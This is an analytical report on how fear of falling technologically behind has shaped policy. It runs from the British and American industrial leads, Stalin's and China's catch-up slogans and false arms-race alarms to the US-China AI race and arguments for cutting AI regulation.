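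Ding credits iron machinery. Henry Cort's puddling process, patented in 1784, made wrought iron cheap. Britain earned little from iron exports, but iron machines gradually spread through farming, printing, food processing and textiles. Mechanical technology accounted for almost half of all British patents between 1711 and 1850, and the textile industry for only 15%.

The French knew about the same inventions as the British and had better science, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, repair and improve machines. These mechanics learned through apprenticeships, night lectures and local societies, and by the middle of the nineteenth century about 200,000 people belonged to associations that spread technical knowledge. The École Polytechnique in Paris trained excellent engineers, but until the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into private business.

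Economists disagree about how widely productivity growth was spread across British industries. Deirdre McCloskey estimated that 56% of the growth between 1780 and 1860 came from outside textiles, iron and transport, while Nicholas Crafts put the figure at 27%. Crafts later conceded that his method might have understated progress in those other industries. If the 27% estimate is right, Britain's growth fits the leading-sector account better than Ding allows.

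### How America overtook Britain

Many accounts of Britain's decline concentrate on Germany, which dominated the new chemical industry. Germany's whole economy did overtake Britain's, growing from about three-quarters of its size in 1871 to 14% larger in 1913. But German workers remained less productive than British ones:

| Output per worker (Britain = 100) | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
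| About 1871 | 90 | 60 |
| About 1891 | 94 | 61 |
| About 1911 | 118 | 76 |

The leading-sector account therefore does not easily explain why the United States, rather than Germany, became the most productive country. Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacture, in which specialised machine tools cut parts so uniformly that workers can assemble them without filing each one to fit. American clockmakers and gunmakers developed it early in the century, and makers of sewing machines and many other goods later adopted it. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding said that Britain, France and Germany also built very sophisticated machine tools, but that American firms adopted them across more industries.

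He again attributes the difference to engineers. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded American colleges that taught "mechanic arts", and professional associations linked engineers in different industries. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but taught them mostly theory, and their ties to industry were weak.

Other historians think the United States mechanised because it had abundant natural resources, and that Britain's slower pace was a sensible response to different conditions. If so, more engineers would not have closed the gap. It is also uncertain when the United States overtook Britain. In total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour, it was still slightly behind in about 1910 and clearly ahead only by 1920. If the later date is right, the First World War could be part of the cause, and electricity, which Ding thinks spread too late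 to matter, would have had another decade to take effect.

### Britain after it lost the lead

Britain fell behind the United States even though its own productivity kept growing. Between 1870 and 1913, British output per hour grew by 1.2% a year, or about two-thirds in all, while America's grew by 1.9% a year. That 0.7-point gap was enough for the United States to overtake Britain, but only over decades, which gave British governments time to adjust.

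Britain reduced the number of its possible enemies. In 1901 it gave up its right to share control of any canal across Central America, and it soon withdrew most of its warships from American waters. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The navy could then concentrate on Germany.

The United States overtook Britain in productivity and became its most important ally. Germany had not caught up with British productivity when it fought Britain in the two world wars. It was dangerous because it was large, close and hostile.

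The two world wars were still ruinous for Britain. The first killed more than 700,000 British servicemen and increased the national debt more than tenfold. Yet the empire reached its greatest extent just after that war, about twenty years after Britain lost its lead. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922, taking about a fifth of the country's land, but Irish nationalists caused this, not a more advanced foreign power.

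The Second World War killed about 450,000 Britons and used up most of the country's foreign reserves. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947. Between 1945 and 1965 the number of people under British rule outside the United Kingdom fell from about 700 million to 5 million. Britain's economic weakness hastened the loss, but France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, which had quite different economic histories, also lost their empires within thirty years of the war. Nationalism in the colonies and the cost of resisting it explain more of the loss than Britain's position relative to the United States does.

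Britain itself was not conquered and did not come close to collapse, and its income per person was about four times as high in 2000 as in 1913. It came closest to being dominated by another country in 1956, when it and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw.

### How much did the American alliance matter?

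In 1940, before the United States entered the war, Britain held off a German invasion with its own navy, fighter aircraft and radar. Being close to the technological frontier mattered more then than leading it. But Britain was running out of dollars, and from March 1941 the American Lend-Lease programme supplied the British Empire with about $30 billion of goods. Without this help, Britain might have had to make terms with Germany. Britain had also nearly exhausted its American credit in early 1917, just before the United States joined the First World War.

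The alliance therefore explains much of Britain's success in the two wars and its security after 1945. Britain owed the alliance partly to its own concessions and partly to luck, since the new leader was an ocean away and wanted no British territory in Europe. A declining leader bordering a hostile successor could not count on the same outcome.

A French army overran the Netherlands in 1795, when Dutch income per person was still the highest in the world, and France annexed the country in 1810. France was poorer per person but had more than ten times as many people. Britain overtook the Dutch in income per person only in 1808, after years of French control and disrupted trade, so the conquest may have caused the loss of the Dutch economic lead rather than resulted from it.

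### The alarm over Japan

In the 1980s many Americans thought their country was about to repeat Britain's decline. Japanese firms had come to dominate consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. The historian Paul Kennedy compared the United States with late Victorian Britain, and Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator, called Japan "the undisputed world economic champion". In 1987 Henry Kissinger predicted that Japan would inevitably become a major military power too. In a 1990 *New York Times* poll, 58% of Americans thought Japan's economic power threatened American security more than the Soviet Union's military power did.

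One source of the alarm was the Fifth Generation computer project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran from 1982 to 1992. It aimed to build computers that could reason, using logic programming and many processors working in parallel. The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

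Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had an influence abroad out of proportion to its size. The South Korean analyst Hwang (1992), in *The Merits and Demerits of Fifth Generation Computer Research*, credits it with prompting Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, an American research consortium of computer and electronics firms. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about a billion dollars on it over the next decade, more than twice what Japan had spent. An American assessment from the time, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), described almost unanimous agreement that national security required the United States to keep its technical dominance in computing.

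The Japanese computers worked, but the Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that customers in Japan and abroad ignored them, even though the ministry gave the software away. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that specialised machines had little to offer. Similarly, a *New York Times* article of June 1992, quoted by the economist Thayer Watkins, reported that Japan's high-definition television was reaching the market after two decades of work, just as some engineers expected digital technology to make it obsolete. Executives told the *Times* that the computer project had at least trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

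### Why Japan did not overtake America

Japan's income per person reached 81% of the American level in 1990 but fell to 73% by 2007. Its total factor productivity grew by 2.4% a year between 1983 and 1991, then by 0.2% a year during the rest of the 1990s. Ding regards this as the case that most damages the leading-sector account, because Japan led in the industries the account considers decisive but did not overtake the United States. He thinks the United States stayed ahead because it trained more software and computer engineers and because businesses throughout its economy used computers.

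Japan's financial crash is a rival explanation for its slowdown. Japanese share prices fell by about 60% between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, land prices followed, and banks spent years carrying bad loans. This could have slowed growth even if Japanese firms had used computers as well as American ones did. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang adds that Japan was always too small to catch up and then avoided the economic reforms it needed. Japan had about half as many people as America, so it would have needed about twice America's income per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy had reached 71% of the size of America's by the early 1990s.

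People who raised the alarm can argue that it worked, since American firms regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993, after Washington had subsidised chip research and pressed Japan to buy more foreign chips. But Intel's success with microprocessors and South Korean competition in memory chips also helped the American firms. The forecast was wrong about security as well as growth, because Japan, an American ally with American bases on its soil, did not turn its wealth into a military threat.

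### Problems with Ding's comparison

Ding chose the first two cases because the leader changed after a technological revolution in each. They suit his aim of tracing how such changes happen, but, as Geddes warned, cases chosen by their outcome cannot show how often a revolution changes the leader. Ding also concedes that the Japanese case gives his theory only modest support. Japan neither spread computers more widely than the United States nor overtook it, and a country can fail to overtake for many reasons.

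Ding's tests are also fairly easy to pass. For the first industrial revolution he lists three possible general-purpose technologies: mechanisation, the steam engine and the factory system. His theory succeeds if any one of them fits, and only mechanisation does. He gives the leading-sector account three chances too, but picking the right technology in hindsight is much easier than picking it in advance. In the roundtable, Daniel Drezner makes the related complaint that the theory is of little use to a government that cannot yet tell which technology will matter. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs in patents, such as how many different fields mention a technology.

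Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the same difficulty about skills. Ding's evidence ranges from mechanics' night classes to computer science degrees, and they want him to say in advance which institutions should work. He replies that different institutions can serve the same function over time. That is reasonable, but researchers may then be tempted to find good training wherever a technology happened to spread.

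### What being first is worth

Even with these weaknesses, the cases suggest that invention is not what matters most. France around 1800, Germany around 1900 and Japan in the 1980s each led in important sciences or industries, but none became the most productive economy. Adoption takes longer than invention and depends on thousands of firms, so a rival cannot steal it or copy it quickly. A country that invents little can do well if it has the skills to use what others invent.

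This holds better for economic growth than for war, where a gap in one product can matter at once. In 1914 Britain bought most of its dyes from Germany, including those for its soldiers' uniforms, and depended on German firms for much of its optical glass and for the magnetos that fired its engines. When the war cut off these supplies, the government had to fund new factories quickly. Britain made up most of the shortages within a few years because it already had the necessary chemists, engineers and machine shops.

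## How was the fear of falling behind used before AI?

In his February 1931 speech, Stalin gave Soviet managers ten years to catch up with the advanced economies and told them to acquire technical skills as well as factories.

Stalin also had a more immediate aim in the speech, which was to raise industrial output by 45% in 1931. The target for 1930 had been 31 to 32%, and by his own figures industry had managed 25%. He blamed managers who signed papers without understanding the machinery. *On the Industrialization of Russia*, a teaching edition of the speech, introduces the passage on Russia's defeats as his answer to people who criticised the pace. If falling behind means destruction, almost any harm caused by going faster looks acceptable. But the urgency did not make the target realistic. By official figures, industry grew by only about 20% in 1931, and steel output fell slightly.

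### Stalin's list of defeats

Stalin named six enemies who had beaten Russia because it was backward. Only one of the six cases fits well.

| Enemy | What happened | Was Russia behind in technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Mongol khans | They conquered the principalities of Rus in 1237–40 | Not in general. The Mongols were herders with foreign siege engineers, and the princes did not unite against them |
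| Turkish beys | The Ottomans' Crimean Tatar allies burned Moscow in 1571, and an Ottoman army trapped Peter the Great in 1711 | Not by much, and Russia won most of its later wars with the Ottomans |
| Swedish lords | They routed Peter's army at Narva in 1700 | Yes, but Russia had won the war by 1721 |
| Polish and Lithuanian gentry | They occupied Moscow in 1610–12 | Somewhat, but Russia was in the middle of a civil war |
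| British and French capitalists | They won the Crimean War of 1853–56 | Yes, in rifles, steamships and railways |
| Japanese barons | They won the war of 1904–05 | Hardly. Russia had the larger economy and similar weapons |

In the Crimean War, most Russian infantry carried smoothbore muskets, while British and French rifles were accurate at several times the distance. Russia had no railway to the front, so ox-carts brought supplies hundreds of miles through mud.

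Russia's defeat in the Russo-Japanese War fits Stalin's argument less well. Russia fought at the far end of a single-track railway, with a revolution starting at home. Stalin later described the defeat differently. Yokote (2002), a Japanese study of his views on Japan, quotes his victory speech of September 1945, in which he said that Japan had exploited the tsarist government's weakness and attacked without declaring war.

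Stalin also left out the wars that Russia won. Russia defeated Napoleon in 1812 and took the largest share of Poland when its neighbours divided that country between 1772 and 1795. If Russia was backward throughout its history, that did not stop it from becoming the largest country in the world. Leaving out these successes is the selection problem that Geddes described, applied to a single country's wars. Stalin also omitted one of the best examples for his own argument. In 1918 Germany forced Russia to give up territory with about a third of its population, under a treaty that Stalin's own party signed.

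### What ten years achieved

Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. Much of the technology was foreign. American engineers designed some of the largest plants, including tractor factories that later made tanks, and the government exported about five million tonnes of grain in 1931 to help pay for imported machinery.

The Soviet government took the grain from peasants it was forcing into collective farms. In 1930 and 1931 the police deported about 1.8 million people accused of being rich peasants. Many other peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. The number of horses fell by about half, so many of the new tractors only replaced lost animals. Famine in 1932–33 killed between five and eight million people, mostly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the grain regions of southern Russia.

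Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, ten years and four months after Stalin's speech. By the end of the year it had occupied land where about 40% of the Soviet population had lived. Yet in 1942 Soviet factories built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, while German factories built about 6,000. In 1915, by contrast, Tsarist Russia had struggled even to supply its soldiers with rifles. Stalin was right that the country would soon need heavy industry to survive, although he could not have known the date of the invasion, since Hitler was not yet in power in 1931.

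Stalin was wrong that the Soviet Union had to catch up with the advanced countries to survive. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet income per person was about a fifth of the American level in 1928 and still less than a third in 1940. The Soviet Union survived because it had narrowed the gap in weapons and had a large population and space to retreat. France was much more technologically advanced but fell to Germany in six weeks. Stalin had also weakened Soviet defences by purging thousands of officers in 1937–38 and dismissing warnings of the German invasion. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war.

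Allied aid also helped the Soviet Union. The United States sent about $11 billion of supplies, including some 400,000 trucks and jeeps. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that aid was worth about 5% of Soviet national output in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years. Most of it arrived after the Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow, so it explains the speed of the later Soviet advance better than the country's survival in 1941.

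### Was the forced pace necessary?

The war is evidence that the Soviet Union needed heavy industry, but not that it needed collective farms. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Robert Allen argued that state investment in heavy industry sped up growth, and that consumption per person rose by more than a fifth between 1928 and the late 1930s, whereas earlier estimates had found almost no gain. He then simulated the same investment drive without forced collectivization, with peasants still farming and selling their crops as they had in the 1920s. The simulated economy grew almost as fast as the real one.

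Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski were more critical in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013). They extended the tsarist economy's 1885–1913 trends and compared the result with the economy under Stalin. They estimated that his policies left consumers worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, but better off by 16% after 1941, mainly because so many workers had moved from farms into industry. Someone born in 1928 lost about 1% overall, not counting the harm from political repression.

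This second comparison assumes that tsarist growth would have continued. Allen doubts this, because that growth had depended on wheat exports, and wheat prices collapsed between the wars. Consumption is also a poor measure of whether a country can defend itself, because a tsarist economy with the same total output as Stalin's might have made more cloth and fewer tanks.

Allen's simulation is therefore the better test of Stalin's argument, because it keeps the factories and removes only the collective farms. Defenders of collectivisation reply that peasants were already holding back grain in 1927–28, which threatened to leave the cities hungry, but the government was offering a low price and could have raised it. Even if the country was right to hurry, that did not justify everything Stalin did in the name of speed.

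### The Chinese version

The Chinese phrase 落后就要挨打 ("the backward get beaten") comes from Stalin's speech. Chinese Communists applied it to China's defeats from the Opium Wars onward. In 1949, as Metcalf recounts in *The National Humiliation Narrative*, Mao Zedong declared that China would no longer be "a nation subject to insult and humiliation".

China then repeated the worst Soviet experience. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao aimed to overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years and catch up with the United States in 50. Villagers melted down their tools and pots in backyard furnaces. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on the inflated figures. The famine that followed killed at least 15 million people, and many estimates are about twice as high.

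During the famine the Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts. In July 1960, according to *Mao Zedong's Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference*, Mao told Party leaders that China would have to master modern technology by itself. In September 1963 he blamed China's defeats since the 1840s on a corrupt social system and a backward economy and technology. He wrote that China would inevitably be beaten again unless it caught up within a few decades. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, he rejected trailing behind other countries "at a snail's pace" in a passage he added to a government report, *China Will Take A Giant Stride Forward*.

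After Mao's death, reformers used the same idea to argue for nearly the opposite policy. A speaker in Asia Society's *People Who Fall Behind Will Be Beaten* remembers the government posting the slogan everywhere to show people how far behind the West they were. When Portugal returned Macau to China, Liu Yuanzhen (2000) used the slogan to argue for economic development and opening to the outside world. The slogan could support either self-reliance or foreign trade because it doesn't specify how a country should catch up.

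In the 1990s the Party also made patriotic education routine. A 2014 study of the *People's Daily*, published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that Party leaders had come to think economic success alone would not keep them legitimate. Wang finds that the slogan now encourages Chinese people to see national security as a competition between countries.

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, tells the same history in his speeches on science. In November 2013, according to an official collection of his remarks (2023), he said that the Qing rulers had closed the country and missed the Industrial Revolution, and that Western powers then used warships and guns to reduce China to a semi-colony. He also cited a failure by the Party itself, the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, when China missed another wave of new technology that some of its neighbours used to grow rich. In September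 2013, he had spoken of recovering "the lost two hundred years" and compared scientific competition to rowing upstream, where a boat that stops moving forward drifts back.

Xi worries more about dependence on foreign suppliers than about invasion or, in this report's terms, more about domination than conquest. In 2013 he argued that nobody would sell China the most important technologies now that it had become a competitor. In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021), a speech he gave in 2018, he complained that other countries still controlled key technologies such as advanced chips. In his *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (2024), he called high technology, including AI, the "main battlefield of international competition" and reaffirmed the goal of making China a scientific powerhouse by 2035. American limits on chip exports give him good reason to worry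 about dependence, although being unable to buy the best chips is far less serious than the military defeat that led to the Treaty of Nanjing.

Some Chinese scholars reject the slogan's explanation of history. The historian Zhu Weizheng argued that political backwardness was the fundamental cause of the Qing defeats. His view is close to the first of Mao's two reasons, which the slogan leaves out. China's experience after 1949 also fits the slogan poorly. In late 1950 China was one of the poorest countries in the world, but its troops, with few heavy weapons, drove an American-led army out of North Korea and fought it to a stalemate over the next two and a half years.

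### The German atomic bomb

The Soviet Union and China were behind the countries they feared, but the United States has twice raced against a rival that was much further behind than Americans believed.

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that they could split the uranium atom. The physicist Leo Szilárd, a Jewish refugee from Hungary, feared that Hitler would use this to build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilárd had helped to write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger. In October 1941 Roosevelt approved a bomb programme that became the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American national output in its peak year.

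According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay on the dangers of wrongly believing you are in a race, Germany decided against a similar effort to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Until about then, German and American reactor research had been at a similar stage. Germany then fell far behind because it never built the enormous plants needed to make material for a bomb.

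The Allies were slow to learn that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. An American intelligence team captured papers showing this in Strasbourg in November 1944. At about the same time Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. He resigned, and officials threatened to deport him if he told anyone why. Belfield reports that no other scientist left for this reason. A reader replying to Belfield's essay points out that the others at Los Alamos could have learned what Rotblat knew.

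The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Szilárd and about 70 other scientists had signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition never reached him. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. The government had another reason to continue, because Japan was still fighting and American commanders were planning an invasion.

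The mistaken race against Germany also helped to start the nuclear race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then copied much of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Belfield thinks that without the fear of Germany, nuclear weapons might have arrived about a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death, when international control would have been easier to negotiate. Nobody can know whether they would have taken that long. Physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and the Cold War might have given some government enough reason to pay for a bomb.

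### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back.

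Daniel Ellsberg was then a young economist at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect the money. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the fear worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Army and Navy intelligence gave lower estimates, but officials paid them less attention.

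American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 an official assessment had lowered the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg, whose memoir Belfield follows, wrote that the Soviets actually had four missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. He was by then on loan to the White House and the Pentagon to help plan for nuclear war, according to *Striking Second First* (Inference, 2019), a review of the memoir. He concluded that Khrushchev had passed up his only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, which made it hard to believe that he was planning to conquer the world, as Hitler had.

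The United States had designed its missile force to counter hundreds of Soviet missiles, and it kept expanding that force after learning that there were only a few. By 1967 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Some of this spending made war less likely, because missiles in underground silos were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway.

It also frightened the Soviet Union, as the security dilemma would predict. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev, and that the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, was part of the response. The test is unlikely to have been a response, since Khrushchev had announced it four days before Gilpatric spoke. The link to the Cuban Missile Crisis is stronger. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range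 missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. He backed down, and the Soviet Union then built so many ICBMs that it overtook the United States around 1970.

### Starting a race and stopping one

Belfield concludes that experts should confirm that a rival is racing before they support a crash programme, and be wary of officials who use secrecy to avoid that question. A reader named Christian replies that this judgement relies on hindsight, because in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb. A Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe, and even a small chance of a loss that large can justify a race.

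Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is racing, and that it would inflict a loss of 1,000 if nobody raced against it. A crash programme that halves the chance of that loss is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50. If the programme's expense and dangers total 20, a government is right to start. If new intelligence then lowers the chance that the rival is racing to 1%, the programme is worth only 5, and the government should stop unless the expense and dangers of finishing total less than that.

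In this example, knowing the truth at the start would be worth up to 18, nearly the programme's full cost of 20, because nine times out of ten the government could avoid that spending. But the information has to arrive in time, and the Allies had no satellites to photograph Heisenberg's laboratory.

Belfield accepts much of Christian's reply. He agrees that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, and says he is interested in the fact that the programmes continued after the truth came out. This is the stronger part of his argument, because a government can be excused for starting a race by mistake when it is uncertain, but not for continuing for the same reason once the uncertainty has gone.

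Belfield's cases cannot show how often governments make this mistake. A reader, Stefan, objects that Belfield studies two false alarms in detail but only briefly mentions cases where governments underestimated a rival. For example, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replies that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and did not try to count cases. He also mentions other false alarms. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence predicted hundreds of long-range Soviet bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets made only 93 of the model that had caused the alarm, and it could not reach the United States and return.

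Governments can stop competing, however, as the United States did in 1969 when President Richard Nixon ended its biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Soviet leaders assumed that he was lying and secretly built the largest such programme in history, even after both countries had signed a treaty banning these weapons in 1972. The United States was therefore far behind in biological weapons for about twenty years. It was neither conquered nor dominated, because it could deter an attack with its thousands of nuclear weapons.

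## How did the fear of falling behind become an argument about AI?

American fear of losing an AI race to China began with a published plan, unlike the missile gap, which grew out of guesses about secret Soviet factories. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed Americans well before it had produced results, as Japan's Fifth Generation project had in the 1980s.

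Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the alarm spread. In 2017, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* suggesting that the AI contest might matter at least as much as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to the *New Yorker*, one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

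### From a Senate hearing to chip controls

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work on features such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was predicting a commercial loss, and he wanted lighter regulation.

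Military suppliers predicted that falling behind would mean losing wars. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brought new technology into its armed forces fastest would win wars. He and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

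The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, turned these warnings into policy proposals. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China or defend itself in an age of AI. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

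In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials said that China would otherwise use the chips to modernise its military. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations of chips ahead. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI in The Ideas Letter, quotes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, on the need for "as large a lead as possible". Zuckerberg and the military suppliers had argued that the United States should move faster, and the chip controls added the aim of slowing China down.

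### The entente

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls began, and three ideas then became popular among officials in Washington. Transformer lists them as "short timelines" (AGI was close), "fast takeoffs" (it would arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever had it first could dominate everyone else for good). If all three were true, a country that fell slightly behind might never get the time to adjust that Britain had after 1900.

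Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy based on similar worries in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips. It would then use its lead to press authoritarian countries to move towards democracy, offering a share of AI's economic benefits to those that did and confronting those that refused with much stronger armed forces. He feared that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner, the co-author of the growth models on catastrophic risk, made a more explicitly military case the same year.

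The entente resembles nineteenth-century Western treatment of Japan and China in one respect, because a technological lead would let one group of states set terms for the others. Amodei's terms are far more generous than those of the Treaty of Nanjing, but a government in Beijing that teaches its citizens about the Century of Humiliation might see little difference.

### Two different races

President Donald Trump still described AI as a race but changed its goal. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the release showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would hold back its own.

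The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, begins by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI that the United States is in. It proposes fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and more exports of American technology. But several of the plan's supporters doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes chips, models and software.

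| | Race to AGI | Race for market share and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| How a country wins | It builds AGI before its rivals | Most of the world uses its chips, models and standards |
| What the loser risks | Permanent military and political inferiority | Lost sales, slower growth and dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Whether the result is final | Possibly, if AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage | No, because customers can switch |
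| Policy on selling chips to China | Restrict sales, to slow China down | Sell, so that Chinese firms keep depending on American chips |
| Leading American advocates | Amodei and many Biden officials | Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia |

The two races require opposite policies on chips, so a government cannot choose between those policies on the basis of "we must beat China" alone. The idea of an adoption race resembles Ding's argument that diffusion matters more than invention, but Ding is mainly concerned with how widely a country uses a technology in its own economy. A country could sell AI to half the world while its own hospitals and factories hardly used it.

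How much a government should sacrifice to win also depends on whether it is racing for customers or for AGI. Losing a race for customers is something like Britain's loss of the dye market to Germany, which lasted for decades, though Britain kept its independence. Only losing the race to AGI could lead to anything like conquest, and only if its advocates are right about what AGI can do. People who describe the danger of losing the race to AGI and then ask for help winning customers are claiming more urgency than their policy deserves.

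### Who spread the argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, and three co-authors have studied how technology companies used the race with China as an argument. They found companies citing the race to support export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, depending on what each company wanted. One of the four wrote Transformer's article, which is based on this research.

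In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on the most powerful models. The firm used the site to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though mainly for other reasons. In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race while its head argued against state AI laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including when it argued for looser copyright rules on training data. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favoured AI and oppose policies that would help China lead.

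Companies had help spreading the argument. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded RAND and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where several people who designed the chip controls had worked. It also paid for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer.

These findings are good evidence that companies fitted the argument to their interests. Anthropic and Nvidia both said they wanted America to win, but Nvidia, which makes chips, wanted to export them, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wanted to restrict those exports. The findings are weaker evidence that lobbying caused the policies, because many officials had their own reasons to worry about China and might have restricted chips or rejected regulation without encouragement from industry.

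Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because he thinks China was not in such a race and that American behaviour could prompt it to start. This is another example of the security dilemma. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

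### Giving up regulation to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) examines how this argument is used against safety rules. The paper calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice": governments give up oversight because they believe that each extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters said that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

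Instead of asking whether there is a race, Abiri asks whether deregulation would help a country that was in one. He argues that it would help only if three assumptions were true:

1. Extra speed now produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. A lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer.

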